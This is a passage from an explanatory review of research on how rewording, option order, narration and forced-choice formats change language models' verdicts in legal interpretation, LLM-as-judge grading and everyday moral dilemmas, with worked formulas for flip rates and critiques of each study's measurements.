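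Purushothama and colleagues therefore repeated the count without the four forms that most often produced minority verdicts: the disagreement questions, the negated request for agreement and the list of options with "covered" first. The five remaining forms all gave the same verdict in about a third of combinations. For GPT-4, they did so in 92 of 138 scenarios, or two-thirds. In the other third, GPT-4 changed its verdict at least once among five fairly ordinary ways of asking. These figures are best treated as upper estimates, because leaving out the worst forms after seeing the results makes the models look more consistent.

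High agreement across the five forms did not indicate quality either. The most consistent model, the base version of the one-billion-parameter Llama, gave the same answer across all five forms in 109 of the 138 scenarios, but it had answered "covered" to every scenario under the plain question.

### Whether any wording matches human answers

If one form of the question reliably matched what people think, users could use only that one. Purushothama and colleagues looked for such a form by comparing each model's probabilities with the share of survey respondents who considered the claim covered. They report R², which runs from 0 to 1 and is the proportion of the variation in people's answers explained by a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities.

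GPT-4 achieved the best result, 0.60, with the plain yes/no question. The instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52 with the same question, and no other model exceeded 0.27 with any form of the question. The plain question worked best for only six of the 15 models, so a user can't assume that it will work best for a given model.

GPT-4 tended to be much less divided than the public. The line fitted to its answers predicts that about 82% of people would say "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", and that about 30% would say so when it put all its probability on "not covered".

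GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Its score is partly due to the cut-off, which the researchers set using the same answers they then asked the model to predict. The human majorities are also imprecise because only about 30 people judged each scenario. If the public were evenly split on a question, the sample could easily show a 60–40 majority by chance, and a model that chose the other side would be marked wrong.

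Researchers disagree about whether such a score is good enough. In a separate study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on questions drawn from decided American cases. Its answers matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that a language model can, under controlled conditions, track the public's view at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should not accept a tool's answers without checking them if it is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of when. The two sides largely agree on the figures but disagree about whether to compare the model with actual judges or with the standard a court ought to demand. Wording matters to both positions because Martínez used yes/no questions, the form in which GPT-4 did best in the insurance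 study.

The insurance results are limited evidence about current models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond text prediction to test Judge Newsom's argument for consulting chatbots, which is that training on so much ordinary writing makes them good guides to ordinary meaning. Only GPT-4 had received full commercial training, and none of the 15 models writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers say their results may underestimate what newer models can do.

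*Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026), a follow-up study, tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning on similar insurance scenarios and collected new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt but still did not match human judgments well. The follow-up used fewer question forms than the original. Its result fits the earlier data, in which the most thoroughly trained model was also by far the most consistent. It also suggests that a newer model may give the same verdict across wordings without agreeing more closely with people.

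### Thousands of paraphrases of five contract disputes

Nine fixed forms cover only a small part of what users might type. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi tested many more wordings on just five disputes. He took the disputes from *Generative Interpretation* (2023), in which Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could help courts read contracts. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, then measured the probability of one answer relative to the other for each paraphrase. The answers were highly sensitive to the phrasing, the choice of model, and how Choi converted the output into an answer.

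This design is closer to real use than the nine forms are, since two lawyers with the same dispute would each describe it in their own words. But the results are harder to interpret, because Claude could reword the facts, the question and the disputed term itself. Purushothama and colleagues object that some of the changes were substantial. Contract disputes are often about the exact words, so if a policy covers "landscaping" and a paraphrase asks about "garden work", a different answer might be correct.

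A model's probabilities can also vary widely without its verdict flipping often. Suppose its probability of "yes" ranges from 0.60 to 0.95 across 2,000 paraphrases. At a temperature of 1, that spread would affect how often the model says "yes", but at temperature zero the verdict would never change, because "yes" leads in every paraphrase. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 is much narrower but would flip the verdict repeatedly, because it crosses 0.5. Since the experiment covers only five disputes, it can show how much wording matters in those five but not how often it matters in contract disputes generally.

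Arbel and Hoffman have since reported much steadier results on a different task in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked people and language models to predict what the term had provided. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. They also report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer under various prompts.

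The models also responded to changes that ought to matter. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that the terms favoured the other side, the predictions moved in the direction of the new text. A useful model should respond to changes like these while ignoring prompt changes that make no difference to the question.

These results are compatible with Choi's because the tasks differ. A deleted term has a right answer, and the rest of the contract often points to it. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. Models trained on many contracts will share these expectations and so agree under many wordings. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%. A contested category has no such shared answer, at least where ordinary usage is divided.

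### Two wordings, twenty-five judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on newer models. They tested 25 models as LLM judges, from the older Llama 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 880 items. Each item paired the same text with two instructions that the researchers intended to be equivalent. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate", and both called for a yes or no answer.

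A judge that gives different verdicts to two wordings might have given different verdicts to the same wording twice. To separate these, the researchers put each instruction to the judge twice, which made four verdicts per item. They then calculated

loss from rewording = repeat agreement − paraphrase agreement

where paraphrase agreement is how often the judge gives the same verdict to both wordings. (They subtract the other way round, so their published figures are negative.) Claude Haiku, for example, agreed with itself on 99.8% of repeats when rating summaries for coherence and on 79.2% of paraphrases, a loss of 0.206.

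For a yes/no question, the measure has a simple meaning. Suppose that the judge says "yes" with probability P under one wording and Q under the other. Average repeat agreement is half of P² + (1 − P)² + Q² + (1 − Q)², and paraphrase agreement is PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q). Subtracting one from the other leaves

loss = (P − Q)²

If P is 0.9 and Q is 0.6, repeat agreement averages 0.67, paraphrase agreement is 0.58 and the loss is 0.09. If P is 1 and Q is 0, a complete reversal, the loss is 1. The loss is the square of the difference between P and Q, so modest shifts in probability add little to it. Nearly all of these judges ran at temperature zero, where most gave the same verdict on almost every repeat, so the average loss is close to the share of verdicts that rewording flipped.

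The formula also means that the true loss is never negative and is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities for every item, so showing that it exceeds zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues set a threshold of 0.02 for a loss that matters in practice, though they chose it after seeing results from their first judge. They also treated models from the same developer as related evidence because these share training data and methods.

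| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Average loss | Clears the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Say whether a statement is factual | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better response | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | No |

All four average losses exceed 0.02, but the evidence is too uncertain to establish that the true losses for preference and relevance also exceed it, although preference comes close.

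Coherence is the outlier largely because it has five possible verdicts. A small shift in a judge's scores can turn a 3 into a 4, and most of the disagreements were by one point. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, only about a third higher than for factuality. They note that a different cutoff would have given a different figure.

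The factuality task most resembles a contested classification question in form, because the judge reads one text and answers yes or no. Rewording changed roughly 6 verdicts in 100 on this task, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a loss of 0.012 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.140 for Magistral Small. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among three sizes of Qwen 3, the loss on factuality was 0.060 for the smallest, 0.042 for the middle one and 0.044 for the largest.

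These are grading tasks, though, not disputes over categories, and the designers tried to keep disagreement out of the items. They left out ill-posed factual questions, paired a passage that human assessors had marked fully relevant with one they had rejected, and kept only pairs of responses on which human voters had a clear majority. The loss could well be higher on questions that divide people. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that in Yagubyan's smaller test of two judges, switching between equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

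Another limitation is that the judges are mostly small and mid-sized models, and none are from OpenAI. No independent person or model checked whether the instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing, so some of the measured loss may come from small differences in meaning, such as the one between "accurate" and "factually correct".

Measuring the loss from rewording as repeat agreement minus paraphrase agreement can also make an unreliable judge look steady. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku inside an agent harness (software that lets a model carry out tasks), where they could not control the temperature. On coherence, paraphrase agreement fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, but repeat agreement fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss therefore dropped from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the judge had become less consistent on both measures. For this reason, the researchers draw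 no conclusions about a judge on any task where its repeat agreement was below 90%.

### How a reversed question spoiled an earlier test

The current version of *JudgeSense* replaces one that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after reviewers found serious faults. The researchers had written 75 items into the program but described them as taken from established benchmarks. In every comparison of two texts, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" scored perfectly. One of the factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of the answers.

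Most of the instructions asked whether a text was accurate, but the faulty one asked whether it contained factual errors, so "no" meant accurate. The program compared the answers without accounting for this reversal, so it recorded a judge that correctly answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second as having changed its verdict.

The mistake in the test came to light because every judge appeared to flip at nearly the same rate. Real sensitivity should vary from model to model, as it does in the corrected data. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed all reversed questions from the new version, which probably makes the judges look more consistent, since those questions are among the hardest for them.

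Purushothama and colleagues kept reversed questions but translated the answers to account for the reversal, so their study doesn't have this fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues differ from them over what such questions measure. They treat handling a reversal as a test of comprehension, separate from whether equivalent instructions lead to the same verdict. On that view, much of the inconsistency in the insurance study comes from misreading. The distinction is useful for diagnosing a model, but less useful to someone who needs a verdict. An official who asks "Is this grant unrelated to DEI?" may get a different result from a colleague who asks whether it is related, and the difference affects the applicant even if the model only misread the negative.

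### Whether strict scoring creates the effect

Before today's chatbots, researchers already treated consistency under rephrasing as a basic property of language models. By 2024, they had found that formatting alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks, and that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked first.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, question how much of this sensitivity comes from the models. They start with examples, including one where relabelling the options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions. They argue, in Bellibatlu and colleagues' summary, that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. When an LLM judge scored the answers instead, the results varied much less between prompts.

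Rigid scoring can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is, in two ways. A program that looks for an exact match might accept "12" and reject "The answer is 12", so a wording that encourages full sentences appears to make the model worse at arithmetic. Other programs don't have the model write an answer and instead compare the probabilities it gives each listed option, a method called log-likelihood scoring. If the model would have begun its reply with "The", every option has a low probability, and tiny differences between them decide the result.

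A single forced label reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Purushothama and colleagues read their verdicts from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, a kind of log-likelihood scoring. The objection is a serious one for some of their models. The base Llama with one billion parameters never gave "covered" a probability above 0.29 under the plain question, and "not covered" always had less. At least 42% of its probability therefore went to tokens that were neither answer, and its verdict depended on which of two unlikely words was slightly more likely.

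Scoring errors can't account for the results from the larger models. Purushothama and colleagues read the base 70-billion-parameter Llama's replies by hand, more than 1,200 in all. The first-token method gave the same verdict as a human reader in about 97% of them and a wrong verdict in 10. Adding "not" had moved that model's verdicts by 44 points, far more than errors at that rate could produce.

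Unreadable answers do not appear to be the main cause of the losses in agreement in *JudgeSense*, even though its program counts them as disagreements. The loss was greatest on the coherence task, where no judge gave unreadable answers more than 0.8% of the time and most gave none. Unreadable answers were a bigger problem on the relevance task, where the program could not read 22% of the answers from one Claude Sonnet model, and the researchers set that result aside.

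Hua and colleagues propose having a language model judge the answers, but the judge also needs instructions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of rewording them. For a benchmark with an answer key, replacing a rigid program with a slightly inconsistent judge may still be worthwhile. When people want the model's classification itself, however, there is no later stage where a more flexible judge could correct it.

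The objection applies best to free-form replies. Someone comparing chatbot answers to two wordings of the trampoline question has to decide whether "it can be considered landscaping" counts as a yes, and a careless rule would record changes of verdict that no reader would see in the replies. The rule matters as much here as it did for Lee and Egbert's repeated runs.

Strict labels can hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. If rewording moves a model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict at temperature zero is "yes" both times, and the program records perfect agreement. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the small losses on their two-answer tasks. Those losses could mean either that the judges are steady when they choose between two passages, or that two possible answers are too few to show how far their scores have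 moved.

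## How order, narration and answer format change the verdict

A verdict can also depend on which answer comes first in a list, who tells the story, and whether the model must pick a label. Some of these changes plainly shouldn't matter, but others give the model a reason to answer differently, in which case a different verdict may not be a fault.

### Position bias and label bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, usually first or last. Label bias is a tendency to favour a label, such as the letter A, whatever it stands for. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may favour the last option because it read that option most recently, and the label "A" because "A" may be a more common token in English than "D".

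Suppose a model must say whether a nursing grant relates to DEI by replying with a letter. Asking twice, with the options swapped, helps to separate bias from content:

| "Related" is A, "not related" is B | "Not related" is A, "related" is B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A (related) | B (related) | Content decided |
| B (not related) | A (not related) | Content decided |
| A (related) | A (not related) | The model favours the first option or the letter A |
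| B (not related) | B (related) | The model favours the last option or the letter B |

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an extreme example from a test of social stereotypes. A model called Laya answered "A" with probability 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when A stood for rich people. If the remaining probability went to B, the log-odds in favour of A were about 1.6 both times, and the content of the options accounted for less than 0.04 of that.

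This swap can't distinguish position bias from label bias, because the letter A is always on the first option. *PageRecall* (2026) ran into this problem when its system answered "D" to 22 of 50 four-option questions and D was also the last option. Separating the two requires lists that print B above A. Let c be how strongly the content favours "related", p the push towards the first option, and l the push towards the letter A. The margin of "related" over "not related" is then roughly

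"Related" first, labelled A: m = c + p + l

"Related" second, labelled B: m = c − p − l

"Related" first, labelled B: m = c + p − l

"Related" second, labelled A: m = c − p + l

The ordinary swap compares the first two lines. If the bias, p + l, is 1 and the case is clear, with c at 4, the margins are 5 and 3 and the verdict stays the same. If the case is close, with c at 0.4, the same bias gives margins of 1.4 and −0.6, and the verdict flips.

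Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position biases models more. *GYROval* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which letters mattered more, and another that found a preference for "A" in 43 models even with the options in random order. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more on legal multiple-choice questions. Replacing the letters with other symbols may not help, because symbols have associations too. *ABCD* (2026) points out that people often use "X" to mark a wrong answer.

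### Order effects in LLM judges

Much of the evidence on order comes from LLM judges that compare two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) swapped the order of the answers and found strong position bias in every judge it tested, usually towards the first answer. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, and repeated some comparisons without swapping to check that the changes in verdict were not just sampling variance.

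A judge can give consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated but change them when the answers are swapped. On a set of software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeats, but it preferred the same answer after a swap only 23% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the same answer after a swap in 83% of cases on those tasks. The direction of the bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on general questions but the second on software tasks.

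Shi and colleagues found the bias strongest when the two answers were close in quality. The margin formula predicts this, but part of the result follows from how they measured quality. They measured the gap by how often one side's answers won, and counted each inconsistent pair of verdicts as a draw. If a judge is consistent in only half of its comparisons, the win rate must be between 25% and 75%, so a large gap could appear only where the judge was consistent. A consistent judge could still produce a small gap, but judges were often inconsistent when the gap was small.

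Yagubyan used pairs of deliberately close answers and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17, which could be due to chance.

### Newer models, with and without a right answer

Newer models show much less position bias on questions that have a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct option in each position from A to D in more than 14,000 exam questions. When the models answered directly, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points between positions, compared with 15.3 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The bias was often worse in other languages. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even when it reasoned first. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in the American law school admission test and found no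 significant change in accuracy for any model.

Such averages can hide flips that cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures an LLM judge's position bias by how far its rate of choosing the first answer is from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But if swapping moves ten verdicts towards the first answer and ten towards the second, this measure is zero even though 20 verdicts flipped. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) similarly found that correcting for models' bias towards particular answer letters made their answers less lopsided but barely reduced the number that changed with the order.

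Contested questions have received less study, but order seems to matter more for them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. They gave 20 models or settings the facts and an argument for each party, and asked who should win. Then they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

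Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, studied choices with no right answer. He gave four models pairs of qualities, such as honesty and pride, and asked which one a future update should improve. The models had to answer with a letter and without reasoning.

| Question | Models | Results that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test | Leading models | 0.5–6.2% |
| Law school admission test | Small models | 25–30% |
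| Split appeals | Large commercial models | 11–18% |
| Split appeals | Small models | 22–58% |
| Which quality to improve | GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemma 4 31B | 19–20% |
| Which quality to improve | Qwen 3.8 27B, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44–46% |

The tests used different models and formats, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the questions being contested. Yazan also asked each question only once in each order, so some of those flips are sampling variance.

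The 58% figure is for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which did worse than a coin toss. It chose the party listed first 51% of the time, so a test for position preference alone would have missed the problem.

Suttle and Lillis argue that order caused far more variation than repetition did, but their figures support this for only some of the large models. As a baseline, they measured how often each model gave its most common verdict when it saw the facts without arguments. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort did so in 89% of runs, which implies that two runs would disagree 11% to 20% of the time, depending on how the other 11% of verdicts are spread across cases. Reversing the order changed 13.8% of its verdicts, which repetition alone could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, gave its most common verdict in 97% of runs, which implies disagreement of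 only 3% to 6%. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so order clearly mattered for that model.

### The order of facts and earlier questions

There is less evidence about the order of facts within a case, and much of it comes from logic problems. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reversed the premises of problems that tempt people into fallacies, and most models then made fewer of these mistakes, as people do. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a generalisation with a more specific premise. On one type, Code Llama 13B, an older model, went from 0% correct to about 80% when the specific premise came first. Other models got worse with that order, so no order of facts is obviously best.

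*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of grading criteria in the instructions also affects the scores LLM judges give.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also influence a verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Temkit in which the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted 12 models' judgments of an unrelated item, most of all where the model was uncertain. An official who asks a chatbot about 50 grants in one conversation may therefore get different verdicts than a colleague who starts a new conversation for each grant.

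### Everyday moral dilemmas told in different ways

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested narration and answer format together. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded) could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that they needed more information.

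Another model wrote 11 edited versions of each post, which led to 129,156 judgments. The researchers compared each judgment with the same model's most common verdict over three runs on the original post. In a separate test, they kept the post unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

| Change | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
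| Persuasive sentence, such as "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without references to Reddit | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Post sent alone, with no request for a label | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from only 100 posts, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. Across the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of cases with unstable verdicts, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they tested.

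They also conclude that surface edits had no more effect than repetition, because a model's three runs of the original disagreed in 8.3% of cases. But three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than one new run is to differ from the majority. If only two verdicts compete in each dilemma, 8.3% implies that a new run of the original would flip about 3% to 6% of the time. Surface edits therefore probably did have a small effect. It is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose three runs disagreed in 3.9% of cases but whose verdict flipped 7.3% of the time after a surface edit.

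The two retellings flipped an average of 24.3% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to the change in narrative perspective. However, the original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person retelling kept the same narrator. It replaced the forum's question with "Am I at fault?", and the researchers changed the instructions and the names of the verdicts to match. That version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, six points fewer than the third-person version. Much of the effect may therefore come from asking a different question, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but few people would call them an asshole.

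### Where the flips concentrate

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether edits flip the verdicts that already vary from run to run. They ran 200 original posts 15 times each and calculated the normalised entropy, a measure of how widely the verdicts were spread:

NE = −(sum over k of p(k) × log p(k)) / log 5

where p(k) is the share of runs that gave verdict k. NE is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A split of ten runs to five gives about 0.4. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

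Verdicts on posts with higher entropy flipped more often after an edit. The fitted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4, depending on the model. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, although the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

Part of this relationship is automatic, because the researchers compared each edited post in this test with a single run of the original. If runs split ten to five, two runs of an unedited post would disagree about 44% of the time, so sampling variance alone could produce all the flips at an entropy of 0.4. At an entropy of 0.05, two unedited runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so most of those flips probably come from the edits. High entropy is a good sign that a verdict may change, but a verdict with low entropy may also change when the post is presented differently.

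Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped most often (54.0%), followed by verdicts against everyone (50.6%), the narrator (29.8%) and the other party (8.9%). These can't all be average rates per edit. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the total, so the overall rate would be at least 18%, but the researchers report 12.4%. They also give 30.2% for "no one at fault" elsewhere in the paper. The exact rates are uncertain, but "no one at fault" is the least stable verdict on either figure.

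After edits to the post, 58% of verdict flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest changed only whether someone else was to blame.

### Which changes ought to matter

A change to the prompt is irrelevant if a careful person would give it no weight when classifying the case, and informative if it would give them a reason to answer differently. Swapping A and B is irrelevant, and adding a sentence about the weather is irrelevant in nearly any dispute.

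It can be hard to tell whether a small edit changes the substance of a post. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A human reader might reasonably have changed their verdict too. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

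Changing the narrator can add information even when the events stay the same. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a reader may discount a first-person account. A neutral third-person account of the same events sounds as if someone has checked them. The change should make no difference if the prompt identifies the text as a retelling of one side's story, but this prompt did not.

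An admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is more clearly evidence. It suggests a pattern, and many people blame a repeated lapse more than an isolated one. But American courts generally do not let lawyers use someone's past acts to show that they acted the same way again. So whether the admission should count depends on what the verdict is for, and competent people can disagree about that as well.

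Some sentences added in the narrator's defense made models more likely to blame him. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which has made her anxious before. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault, but three blamed him after an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, sentences like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A confident denial seems a weak reason to reverse a verdict, though it could be evidence of stubbornness. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found something similar with models acting as jurors. A statement from the defendant left about 70% to 80% of their decisions unchanged, but one juror moved from not guilty to guilty after reading an expression of regret.

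A change to a prompt can alter both relevant content and irrelevant presentation. Suttle and Lillis separated the two by first giving models only an argument against the verdict that each had reached on the facts alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its verdict in 11% of trials. It did so in 55% when the same argument was presented as a user's objection in a conversation that included the model's earlier answer. The argument is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but the extra 44 points came from the conversation, which added nothing about the law or the facts. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict less often when it could see its earlier answer.

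### Giving reasons before the verdict

An explanation can affect the verdict only if the model writes it first. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 13% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 30% of Qwen2.5's. It also slightly reduced how often the models blamed one side alone, from 71.0% of cases to 67.2%.

By contrast, moving the instructions into the system prompt raised one-sided blame to 78.8%. GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive, changing 39% of its verdicts. The researchers describe the instructions as identical, but the system prompt they print defines the verdicts more briefly, which may explain some of the changes.

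A model can explain its reasoning before or after giving its verdict, and neither order is obviously the correct one. On exam questions, reasoning usually makes a model less sensitive to other changes in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step reduced position bias in most of those they tested, and that models trained to reason at length showed almost none.

This benefit largely disappears on contested questions. Suttle and Lillis's results on the split appeals include ten pairs of similar models or settings that differ in how much they reason. The model or setting that reasoned more was more sensitive to order in seven pairs, less sensitive in two and equally sensitive in one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that asking LLM judges to reason first made extreme position bias more common.

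van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one verdict under all three structured prompts in 69.2% of cases with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% and 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, well above GPT-4.1's 58.9%, but those models differ in more than reasoning.

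When a model rechecked its conclusion in its written reasoning under all three prompts, its verdicts matched in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck their conclusions on the same posts, which suggests that those dilemmas were hard, so the rechecking probably didn't cause the changes.

### How forced choice removes "it depends"

A forced choice between yes and no would have ruled out the "it depends" that Bard gave Judge Newsom. It can also make a weak preference look strong.

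Suppose a model that can answer freely says "it depends" 94% of the time, "yes" 5% and "no" 1%. If a forced choice removes "it depends" and keeps the ratio of the other two the same, the model says "yes" 83% of the time. If a small change in the prompt moves three percentage points from "yes" to "no", the forced choice instead produces "no" 67% of the time, even though the model would still say "it depends" 94% of the time if allowed. Real models may not keep the ratio fixed, because demanding a verdict also changes the prompt.

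Models that are allowed to abstain don't always do so. Yagubyan's judges could declare a tie, but they often chose a winner between answers they scored almost equally. Models that do abstain can look very stable. In the stereotype test in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, one model, Jev, almost always declined to choose between the groups and flipped on 1% of items, while Laya almost never declined and flipped on 22% to 33%. Jev's stability doesn't help someone who needs a decision, but declining may be the better answer when the question gives no basis for choosing.

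van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the forced choice by sending the post with no instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. It put 21.0% of them in the category for replies without a verdict, while the structured prompts produced such answers at most 2.0% of the time, even though "not enough information" was on the list. Replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

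The 55% figure overstates how many judgments changed, because the sorting was unreliable. Two people also sorted 59 of the replies. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one of them on 47.5% of these replies and with the other on 55.9%, while the two people agreed with each other on 67.8%. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is more reliable than the 55% figure.

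Free-form replies are not necessarily closer to what a model would conclude if it weighed the case. A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want comfort, and a model trained to be helpful may offer that instead of a judgment. The same model could therefore give opposite impressions of the same case to an official who asks for a label and an applicant who asks for advice.

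## Why borderline cases flip most, and what a flip shows

Rewording, reordering or reformatting a question shifts the margin between the two verdicts, and the verdict flips if the margin crosses zero. When the margin starts close to zero, a small shift is enough. People also waver over such cases, so a flip may be evidence about the case more than about the model.

### How far a new wording can move the margin

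Suppose a model favours one verdict by a margin m, and an equivalent wording adds a random amount to that margin. If these amounts average zero and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, the chance that a new wording reverses the top verdict is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/s)

where |m| is the size of the margin and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

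| Margin | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21% | 34% | 42% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 2% | 16% |
| 4 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2% |

These flips would occur even at temperature zero. Two new wordings would disagree with each other more often than one new wording would disagree with the original, because either new wording could reverse the answer. At a margin of 0.4, with s at 1, they would disagree about 45% of the time.

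The values of s are invented, and the formula is only an illustration. It assumes that there are two possible verdicts, that the model answers without reasoning first, and that the shifts from all wordings come from the same distribution. The last assumption is too simple, because adding "not" to a question moves verdicts much more than changing "yes or no" to "no or yes".

The shifts may not average zero either. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked small models yes/no questions about images, then added an unrelated passage of text. The new margin was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

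new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, the slope a was 0.55 and the intercept b was −1.05 on questions about whether an object was in the picture. A "yes" with a margin of 0.4 therefore becomes a "no" with a margin of 0.83, while a "yes" with a margin of 4 stays a "yes" with a margin of 1.15. On this line, the flips are still concentrated among the close calls, but they all go from "yes" to "no", and every "yes" with a margin below about 1.9 flips.

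When s is 1, adding a shared push of −1 to the random shift raises the chance of flipping from 34% to 73% for a "yes" with a margin of 0.4. The chance for a "no" with the same margin falls to 8%.

### Evidence that close calls flip most

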